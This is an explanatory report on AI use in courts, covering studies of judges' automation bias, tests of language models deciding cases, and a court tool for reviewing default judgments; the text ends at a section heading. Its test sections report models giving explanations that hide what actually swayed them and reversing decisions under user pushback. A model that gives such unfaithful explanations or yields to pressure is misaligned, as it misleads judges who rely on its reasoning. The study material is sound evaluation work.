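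Suppose requiring money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge counts each detention as a harm of 10. The expected harm of requiring bail is then 5. The defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being rearrested, and the judge counts the blame they would expect for that as a harm of 40. The expected harm of release is therefore 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the judge requires bail. If a recommendation halves the harm from blame to 20, the expected harm of release falls to 4 and the judge chooses release, even though their estimate of the risk is still 20%.

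Making the tool more accurate would not remove this effect. Better predictions might change the 20%, but judges would still be blamed less for following the recommendation. A tool with a good record might even protect them more, because following it is easier to defend and departing from it is harder. A label warning that the tool makes mistakes has a similar weakness, because it may reduce judges' confidence in the recommendation, but that confidence isn't why a judge trying to avoid blame follows it.

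Almost all court rules on AI say that the judge remains responsible. These rules won't make it harder for judges to deflect blame onto a recommendation unless colleagues, reporters and voters also hold the judge responsible when something goes wrong. A court could do more by reviewing accepted recommendations as often as rejected ones, so that accepting a recommendation is no longer the safer choice for the judge.

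Fear of blame can also push judges towards harsher decisions. Albright mentions that after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. The departure warnings in Chinese courts could create the same pressure. Albright's study doesn't test this effect, because Kentucky's law recommended only leniency.

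The evidence that the recommendations gave judges cover from blame is weaker than the evidence that they affected decisions. Kentucky's judges may simply have done what the legislature wanted, or avoided the small effort of giving a reason. They may also have learned that the state considered moderate risk low enough for release. Albright's latest abstract describes the results only as "consistent with" recommendations changing the downsides of judges' decisions. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to keep the advice the same and vary its source or the penalty for a mistake.

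### Studies in which judges ignored the tool

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed mostly US research on risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. They do not discuss Albright's study.

The first randomised field trial of a risk tool with judges covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. When they received it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they were no better or worse at telling who would reoffend than in the cases without it. The 70% figure is weak evidence that the tool influenced them, because they would often have made the same decision anyway. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*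 (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an early analysis of the trial, suggests that the recommendations were harsher than necessary, so judges may have had good reason to ignore some of them.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this declining use as a reason to worry less about automation bias.

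Judges may often override a tool and still make poor decisions when they do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample had only 62 judges. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

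A judge who often overrides a tool may look independent but still miss most of its errors, so frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias. Suppose a tool gives the wrong recommendation in 20 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides 30 of the 100 recommendations at random. On average, the judge corrects six of the tool's mistakes, leaves 14 in place and turns 24 good recommendations into bad decisions.

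### How both findings can hold

Kentucky's judges also often overrode the tool. After the law took effect, they still required money bail in about half of low- and moderate-risk cases, and in about 70% of cases where the defendant had 13 points. Although many judges rejected the recommendation, its effect was large relative to how rarely judges had granted lenient bail before.

The advice also differed. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for nearly three times the share of defendants who had been getting it, so following the recommendations would have changed many decisions. A tool that mostly recommends what judges would do anyway can't change much. Kentucky's recommendation also came from a state law, which probably influences a judge more than a score on a form.

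The size of the randomised trial explains only part of the difference. If the trial split its 1,891 cases evenly and about 30% had a given outcome, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about four percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a three-point shift, but not one as large as the 15-point average rise among Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants.

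A trial can also find a small effect because the tool is poor. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who respond less to inaccurate advice and finds that testing them with an inaccurate tool understates the tool's potential effect. If real judges behave this way, the modest results of older risk tools may not hold for a drafting system that is usually right.

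### Anchoring on numbers

Even a number that carries no authority can influence a judge. *Inside the Judicial Mind*, by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including anchoring, and found that all five significantly affected their decisions. The judges were somewhat less prone than lay people to two of the errors, but not to anchoring. In another experiment, legal professionals threw loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one.

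Risk scores have a similar effect on lay people. In an online experiment, two groups of US crowd workers rated how likely the same 40 defendants were to reoffend, after seeing each defendant's score from a commercial tool called COMPAS. The researchers had secretly lowered the scores by up to three points for the first group and raised them by up to three for the second. The first group's ratings averaged 3.9 out of 10 and the second group's averaged 6.0. In a related experiment with 225 crowd workers, a written warning about possible racial bias in the scores did not significantly change how accurately people predicted reoffending. These participants had no legal training and no responsibility for a real defendant, so the size of the effect may be different for judges.

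*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice more closely if they saw it at the start than if they first made a provisional judgment. This is some of the best support for having judges decide before they read an AI draft. It suggests that, in the rent dispute, a judge who writes down 450 euros before opening a draft that says the tenant owes nothing will be less swayed by it than a judge who reads the draft first.

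### Planted errors

As of late 2026, no study seems to have given sitting judges AI drafts with planted errors and counted how many errors the judges corrected. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges instead tested whether a model's reasoning strengthens a judge's first view.

The closest evidence comes from a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, described by Albright, of criminal cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences that judges gave. People made these errors, not a machine, but judges still acted on wrong advice in real cases, and they could have caught the errors by redoing the calculation.

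Most research on lawyers and law students has relied on their own accounts of how they check AI output. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or careful students may find more invented citations. The survey did not test whether the students could spot errors, and the paper leaves the study of judges to future research.

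An experiment that plants errors in a tool's output to test whether judges catch them would need to include omissions as well as invented citations. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reader can find an omission only by redoing the tool's work, so an experiment that planted only false citations could greatly overstate how well judges catch errors.

### From a risk level to a four-page draft

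A court-approved drafting system could protect judges from blame in the same way as Kentucky's recommendation. If an appeal court overturns the judgment, the judge can say that the court's own software produced the reasons and that colleagues use it every day. A private chatbot account offers no such protection, and judges like Neals, whose chambers used ChatGPT without approval, attracted more blame as a result. Protection from blame should therefore be a bigger problem in places like Shenzhen than where judges use AI secretly. It may also matter less in a 900-euro rent case, where few people will ever hear about a mistake, than in a bail decision.

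Anchoring should carry over most easily when the draft proposes a number, such as damages or a prison term. The effect of the draft's written reasons is harder to predict from bail research, because a risk level comes with no argument. *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024) provides some evidence from lay people. In the first experiment, 196 participants read about a parole request and an insanity plea, gave their view on a 100-point scale, and then read an argument for one side. The argument moved them by 5 to 9 points on average, about equally whether it came from an "AI legal advisor" or a human one, although they tended to approve less of the AI. In the second, 211 participants read opposing arguments from a human and an AI. They trusted the AI less, especially on moral matters, but its arguments persuaded them about as much as the human's. A judge's distrust of AI may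 therefore offer little protection against a persuasive draft. However, judges have much more practice than lay people at weighing arguments, and they normally hear both sides.

Rejecting a draft takes more work than rejecting a score. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation with two words, while a judge who disagrees with a draft may have to rewrite four pages. A score also saves little work, so a judge who finds it unhelpful loses little by ignoring it. This may be part of why Virginia's judges used their scores less over time. Drafts save hours, and judges with heavy caseloads will probably keep using them even if they have doubts. In Pakistan, judges already delegated substantive work to the chatbot in about a fifth of their prompts.

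A draft judgment gives the judge much more to check than a bail risk rating does. A judge can't tell from a rating of "moderate" which answers produced it, but can compare a draft's claim that the heating failed on 11 November with the tenant's email. Judges also usually have more time for a written judgment than for a bail decision. Both differences help judges catch errors in the text, but not omissions, such as a plumber whom the draft never mentions.

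Some judges think they catch such gaps by writing the reasons themselves. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen report on focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One said that writing the difficult part of a judgment is a way of thinking the result through. Another lets an assistant prepare a chronology but still goes back to the individual documents when writing. These are opinions from a small group, mostly in senior courts, and the judges thought AI help with drafting might make more sense in busier courts.

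An experiment could test whether they are right. Researchers would give every judge the same rent file and ask half to write the judgment from the file alone and half to revise an AI draft with an invented precedent, a wrong date and no mention of the plumber. The first group is essential because judges working without a draft also overlook evidence. If a third of the first group and two thirds of the second missed the plumber, the difference would be a fair estimate of the draft's effect. Telling some of the second group that a clerk wrote the draft would show whether judges check a machine's work less carefully than a person's.

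## Tests of what language models get wrong when they decide cases

Invented citations are the best-known error in AI drafts, but researchers who gave language models whole cases to decide have found others that a judge would not catch by searching a legal database. For example, some models change their answer when the order of the two sides' arguments is switched. These findings matter most when the AI writes the first draft, as JudgeGPT already has for some judges in Pakistan.

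### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the appeal, a military commander challenged his conviction for helping another army commit war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his support specifically at the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the original experiment, varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction because it required no such proof, and others received one that supported reversal because it did. The defendant either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the court and showed no remorse. His character was meant to have no bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times. The rates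 below are calculated from the differences they report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Convictions GPT-4o upheld | Convictions judges upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported the conviction. The judges' rates are rough because only about eight judges received each combination of defendant and precedent, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

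Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. That is generous, because GPT-4o still upheld 38 of 50 convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal. This was not necessarily a legal mistake, since the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but the researchers suspect a bias towards upholding lower courts. GPT-4o also read only summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for it. When the test was repeated with six other models, most also followed precedent more than sympathy. At one setting, GPT-4.1 did the opposite of what the precedent supported.

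In a further test, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account. The precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions, but 89% of its explanations still mentioned precedent. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but none of its explanations mentioned this. The human judges never mentioned sympathy either. A draft that cites the right precedent therefore gives reviewers only weak evidence that the precedent determined the outcome.

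### A car accident with an expected answer

War crimes appeals are rare, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a second experiment with a more ordinary case. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a crash. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied.

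A court in Wyoming must use the law of the place where the crash happened. A court in South Dakota uses the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the crash happened and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions in total.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 200 times in 2025, and it chose the expected law every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges clearly favoured the more sympathetic party.

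The judges' figure understates how well they did. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges chose the expected law, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard allows only one answer, so some of the other 26 judges may have used their discretion properly. The judges also had only 50 minutes.

Other answers were plainly wrong. Seventeen judges who should have applied Kansas law in South Dakota chose Nebraska law instead. Nine of them looked at where the parties lived when the trial took place, not when the accident happened. GPT-4o chose the expected law in 90% of runs, but made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers. A reviewing judge could catch this error by checking one date against the file.

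### Is stricter rule-following better judging?

Formalist lawyers, who think judges should apply the law as written, would welcome GPT-5's result because its answer was predictable to a lawyer and did not depend on whether the plaintiff was likeable. Legal realists reply that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result, and that this helps keep the law acceptable to the public. In the accident case, the judges applied the damages cap 31% of the time, although the expected answers required it 46% of the time. Many of the judges may have thought the cap was unfair to a badly injured passenger.

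In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional, which helps the realists' case. But the court did so in a ruling that everyone could read and criticise, whereas a judge who avoids a cap by quietly choosing another state's law gives people no such opportunity.

Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much like a group of 91 law students. They argue that GPT-4o must therefore be a worse judge than professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do. This argument is weak because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm and worse at most other parts of the job.

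Whoever is right, when a model follows rules strictly, the reviewing judge has to check whether the law allows an exception, because the draft may not mention one. Suppose the lease in the rent dispute required the tenant to report faults by registered letter, and she sent an email. A draft could apply the clause correctly and award the landlord 900 euros, but the judge would still have to ask whether the law allows a court to excuse the missing letter.

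### The side with the better advocate

The landlord may also have a lawyer when the tenant does not. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much such an imbalance sways an AI judge. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers chose at random which advocate argued for which side, then had 20 models or model settings decide the cases, producing about 24,000 decisions.

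If the advocate made no difference, each one would win half of its contests. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half. An advocate that wins 75 of 100 contests gives a score of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the highest possible score is 0.5. On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time.

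The AI judges were swayed partly by the substance of the arguments, as judges should be. GPT-4o usually beat another copy of itself when only it had a summary of the arguments from the real case. But the AI judges also responded to something that lawyers may not value. They consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates' rankings may not be a reliable standard, though, because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

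Rodriguez suspected that his drafting tool had favoured the plaintiffs because they had filed more briefs. Suttle and Lillis found no such general preference. Qwen3 models favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A lawyer who knows which model a court uses could therefore adjust the number of points to suit it.

In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) warns that an easily persuaded model gives a structural advantage to people who can afford the best advocate, human or AI. Human judges may have the same weakness, and Suttle points out that nobody knows whether they or models are easier to persuade. The advantage may be smaller in routine cases with a clear answer. A court could try to reduce it by having the system write the best case for each side before it drafts the judgment, but the court would need to test whether this works.

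Some judges may try to test a draft by arguing against it in the chat. Suttle and Lillis showed models a decision the models had made earlier, along with an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% to 66% of trials, depending on its settings, but in only 11% to 18% when it received the argument without its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in at most 11% of trials after seeing their earlier answers. With some models, then, a changed decision is mainly a response to the user's pushback, and the judge still has to work out whether the first draft was wrong.

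### Same case, different answer

A drafting system can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in 2025 by repeatedly asking GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide the same legal disputes. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to its lowest value. Posner and Saran report that some models were still inconsistent on up to half of the questions.

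Newer models seem more consistent. Suttle and Lillis repeatedly gave models the facts and the legal question without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer to a case 95% to 97% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 89% to 93% of the time. These results are not directly comparable with those of the older test, which counted unstable questions rather than answers. Even if only 5% of answers differ from the model's more common answer, about 50 in every 1,000 difficult cases would get a result that another run would probably reverse.

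Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments had a larger effect, changing the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1 and 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed the winner in 58% of trials with GPT-5 nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting. That model had seemed hard to persuade in the main contest, probably because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

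The sums that models award may vary even more. In a small test reported in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), Sierra Liu ran each version of a workplace discrimination case ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded between $20 million and $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking between $8 million and $35 million. Some of this spread may come from the employer's prestige, which Liu deliberately varied between versions.

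A judge who receives only one draft doesn't see this variation. Running the system again with the parties in a different order would reveal some of it, and a court could treat disagreement between the two drafts as a warning.

### JudiFair: changing one irrelevant fact

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legally irrelevant facts change the criminal sentences that language models give. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. The resulting dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions of case facts. The researchers used it to measure three kinds of unfairness in 16 models, 15 of which they ran at the lowest temperature.

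Inconsistency is the share of cases in which changing an irrelevant detail changes the defendant's sentence. It averaged more than 15% at the lowest temperature. Some of this inconsistency is probably random, since models can give different answers to the same case.

Bias means that a detail consistently makes sentences longer or shorter. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons per model, so at the usual 5% threshold about five would look significant by chance. For 14 of the 15 models, the number of significant results was itself significantly higher than chance would explain. Models generally treated women more leniently when the defendant's sex affected the sentence. They also tended to give people with rural household registration longer sentences when registration had an effect.

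Imbalanced inaccuracy means a model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. Suppose every defendant really received 12 months. A model gives all urban defendants 13 months, but half of the rural defendants 6 months and the other half 20. Both groups average 13 months, so the averages show no bias, but the typical error is one month for urban defendants and seven for rural ones. Fourteen of the 15 models had this problem too.

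Many of these biases match patterns that earlier research found in human sentencing. More accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned those patterns better. A court that tests a system only against past judgments could therefore approve a biased one.

The results are weaker evidence about the systems a court would use today. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and had no reasoning mode. They were also too inaccurate for a court to rely on, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

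Public opinion can also shift a model's answer. *LLM Safety in Judicial AI* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which five older models set compensation in 10,000 Chinese labour disputes, first without and then with statistics on angry social media comments. With the statistics, DeepSeek V2.5's awards rose from about 1.4 times the real amount to 1.5 times, and Farui-plus's rose from 1.9 times to 3.9 times. The statistics replaced part of the original prompt, so public anger may not explain the whole increase. Courts can keep social media out of their systems, but it is harder to stop lawyers from describing public outrage in their briefs.

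### What newer models have fixed

Language models have improved most clearly at applying a known rule to clear facts. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout chose the expected law in 50% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 100%. GPT-5's explanations also avoided the confusion about dates that had misled GPT-4o and many judges.

The advocate and the order of arguments still affected the decisions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini 3 models, although order had less effect on them than on most small models. Newer models are available, so these percentages may be too high for a system that a court adopts now. But greater legal knowledge may do less to reduce the effects of advocate and order, because they appeared in cases where the law allowed either answer.

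The evidence on bias is less clear. Hu and colleagues found that newer and larger models were no fairer, but their sample ended in 2025. The only reasoning model they discuss separately, from DeepSeek, was not significantly fairer than the others.

### Errors in one draft and errors across a thousand

A judge can find some of these mistakes with only the draft, the case file and the law. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on each step of deciding simple Chinese traffic-accident cases. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.919 out of 1 for how closely their reasons resembled the real ones. But for naming the right articles of law, GPT-4o mini scored 0.083 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten, scored only 0.535. Retrieval should help models name the right articles, and a judge can look up every article that the draft cites.

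Mistakes at an early step are harder to notice, because everything after them can follow logically. When Gemini 3 Pro worked through whole cases without correction, its first mistake in about half of them was in identifying the disputed issues. To catch this, the judge has to list the issues from the claim and the defence (including the plumber, in the rent dispute) before reading the draft.

A judge cannot detect a small bias by reading a single case, however carefully, because the biased sentence can still look reasonable. Suppose a system adds one month to the sentences of rural defendants, and sentences for the offence typically vary by six months around the average. If a judge compares ten rural defendants with ten urban ones, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly three months between the two averages, enough to hide the bias. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the typical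 chance gap falls to about a quarter of a month, so the extra month stands out.

A preference for the better advocate is just as hard to see, because a draft that sides with the stronger argument looks like good judging. A court or an outside auditor can test for either problem as these researchers did, by running the system on the same case twice, changing only the defendant's registration or the quality of one side's brief, and repeating this across many cases. The test has to use the court's own system and instructions, because the effects differed so much between models.

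## Signalling uncertainty and deferring: the review of default judgments

Tests on thousands of cases show how often a system makes mistakes, but a judge reviewing a single draft needs to know which sentences to doubt. A drafting system can help by marking its uncertain statements and deferring some questions to the judge. Stanford researchers have built and evaluated a related tool for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. The tool checks whether a debt collector's paperwork meets the legal requirements for winning a case that the defendant never answered. It shows court staff the passages behind each conclusion but doesn't write judgments.

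### Winning without an opponent

A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants in Los Angeles respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that under 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that creditors filed up to 4.7 million debt collection cases across the United States in 2022.

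Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. A debt may be sold several times before anyone sues, so the plaintiff may have the wrong amount or no proof that it owns the debt. Since 2014, California has required debt buyers to file sworn business records and a copy of the contract or a similar document. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" if they have not complied.

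With no opponent to point out a missing page, the court's own staff are the only check. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per request to verify more than a dozen points in a file that averages 55 pages.

### The defects in 188 files

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Law students spent an average of 14 minutes on each file. Three of them labelled every file independently, and the researchers used the majority label.

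The court should have refused judgment outright in 4% of the cases, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late. In 10%, it should have awarded less, because the plaintiff's final request did not match the one in the complaint. In 32%, it should first have required the plaintiff to correct the papers, often because no sworn record supported a figure or an address.

If the 4% held for all 30,000 requests, the court would issue about 1,200 unjustified judgments a year. This estimate is rough because 4% of 188 files is only about eight, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Some defects are also debatable. The students' labels for the date of the last payment agreed only 88% of the time before the majority vote. But the court had evidently been approving almost everything. In a random sample of about 90 requests, it refused none over these requirements, although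 six had defects serious enough for refusal.

### How the tool checks a requirement

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to turn the law into seven requirements, each with its own smaller questions. A file fails a requirement if it fails any of these questions. One requirement concerns the four-year time limit for suing. The complaint must give the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn record must confirm it, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it. The tool, called the Default Assistant, handles each question in five steps:

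1. Software converts the scanned file to text and stores each page separately.
2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables it needs for an answer.
4. Ordinary matching software looks for each quote in the original file, allowing for small differences. It discards any quote it can't find and replaces the others with the exact original wording.
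5. The model receives only the quotes and tables that passed this check. It answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites them.

Staff see the model's answer, the explanation and the quotes, and can click through to the highlighted page. They then decide each question themselves. If the model finds too little evidence, it outputs "Not Satisfied", so missing evidence leads to human attention instead of approval.

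The fourth step removes invented quotes, but it can't determine whether a genuine quote answers the question. The complaint may state that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022, while the bank records show that the last payment was in 2018. The tool therefore asks separately whether a sworn record supports the date. The second step can also miss relevant pages, because the model receives at most ten of some 55 pages per question. Like JudgeGPT's footnotes, the quotes help a reader notice when the model misread a page, but not when the search missed one. The researchers report that the search rarely missed relevant pages in the files they used for development, but there were only 20 such files.

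Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* argues that a court should be able to see what such a system reviewed, what rule it applied and why it did or did not flag an issue. The explanations and quotes provide much of this. A list of the pages retrieved for each question would also show staff which pages the model had not been given.

### What the accuracy figures hide

To test the tool, the researchers asked 66 law students to review files after 80 minutes of training. The students did half of the reviews with the tool and half without, and had ten minutes per file. With the tool, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time. The table shows the results for 204 reviews in each group. The numbers of defects found are calculated from the published rates.

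| Requirement | Defects | Found without tool | Found with tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 85% | 92% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 90% | 91% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 86% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 88% | 93% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 95% | 98% |
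| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most files meet most requirements. Someone who approved every file without opening it would have been right about 94% of the time, which equals the average for students with the tool and exceeds the 88% for students without it. The number of missed defects is more informative. Students with the tool missed 14 of 89 defects, and students without it missed 22. Six of the eight additional defects caught with the tool involved a single requirement, that the request match the complaint.

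Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer wrongful rejections, which fell from about 140 to 75. This matters to creditors with valid claims, but the Los Angeles court rejects almost nothing, so its problem is wrongful approvals. The tool might therefore help real staff catch more defects than it helped the students catch. Staff also have four minutes instead of the students' ten, which could make the tool more useful or leave them no time to check its output.

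The students corrected most of the tool's wrong answers. For most requirements, though, they accepted a few mistakes that a student without the tool had avoided. These mistakes are some of the most direct evidence of automation bias in a legal task, and they occurred even though every answer came with quotes to check. The students worked for a single evening, so the study can't show whether people check less after six months.

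On its own, the tool was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Students using the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool's accuracy barely changed when the researchers swapped defendants' names for others that suggest a different race or gender.

Larger figures from an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, are still in circulation. That version audited only 100 files, and its best results for any single requirement were 53% fewer errors and 33% less time. Pew Charitable Trusts repeats these two numbers as if they applied to the whole review. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court itself, which should provide the next evidence. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that the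 team has new funding to pilot and evaluate the tool there.

### Scoring each statement

The Default Assistant gives no confidence score. A requirement that the file clearly meets and one that it barely meets both show "Satisfied", so staff don't know which requirements to spend their four minutes on. A drafting system could do better by splitting its text into single statements, such as "the heating failed on 1 November", and scoring its confidence in each one.

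The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. Software can also read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a score based on these probabilities, once adjusted on separate questions, predicted both GPT-4o's errors and when it declined to answer. Stated confidence is more doubtful. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can remain overconfident, and that recent studies question whether the confidence they express leads to good decisions.

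To test calibration, a court needs statements it already knows to be true or false. It groups them by the system's confidence score and compares each group's average score with the share that is correct. Suppose a system scores 80 statements at 95% and 76 of them are true, and it scores another 20 at 80% and 12 of them are true. The first group is perfectly calibrated, since 76 of 80 is 95%. In the second group, 60% are true, a gap of 20 points. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an expected calibration error of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

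The gaps have been larger in tests on court cases. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked two models for the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. The average gap was 16 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 21 for GPT-5.5. Newer models have replaced both, but a court would still have to measure the gap for its own system and cases. Saka also combined the models' scores using a formula that assumed 90% of cases were violations. Only half of the cases in the sample were, and the gap grew to about 46 points. A system calibrated on last year's cases could go wrong in the same way if the mix changes.

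A useful confidence score has to be well calibrated, and it also has to be lower for files that don't deserve judgment than for files that do. A tool that gave every debt file a 96% chance of deserving judgment would be almost perfectly calibrated, because about 96% of them do, but it would be useless for choosing which files to open.

### Repeated runs and second opinions

Another approach is to ask the software the same question several times. If the tenant's debt comes out as 450 euros in nine of ten runs and 900 in the other, the software can report 90% agreement and mark the figure for checking. Swapping the order of the parties' arguments between runs makes this a harder test.

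Agreement between runs can reveal unstable answers, but not a mistake that every run repeats. If the software misreads a scanned "2018" as "2019" before the first run, all ten runs will use the wrong year. A high agreement score would then make the result look more reliable than it is.

A different model gives a better second opinion because it may make different mistakes. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this on 5,314 passages from American judgments, each with a gap where the court had described what an earlier case decided. Models had to choose the right description from five options or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir had removed the right description from the options, so "none of these" was correct.

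Models that write text, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these passages. Demir also tested decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong description in only 30%, but it answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right description was among the options.

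Combining a text-writing model with a decision model worked better than relying on the best text-writing model alone. Gemini alone gave a wrong description for 18.4% of all passages. This error rate fell to 9.4% when the software accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, but the share of passages sent to a person although the right answer was available rose from 3% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost, so the main expense is the reviewer's time.

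### Checking a citation against its source

Software can check a citation at three levels. It can check whether the case or document exists, which would have caught the invented precedents in New Jersey and Bogotá. It can search the source for the quoted words, as the Default Assistant does. It can also assess whether the source supports the claim, but this takes judgement, so the checker is usually another language model, which can also be wrong.

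The third level, whether an authority supports the point it is cited for, matters a great deal. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A drafting system that reports only "citation verified" could therefore mislead a judge. The label should specify what the software checked, for instance "case exists, quotation found, support not checked".

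### Coverage and the threshold

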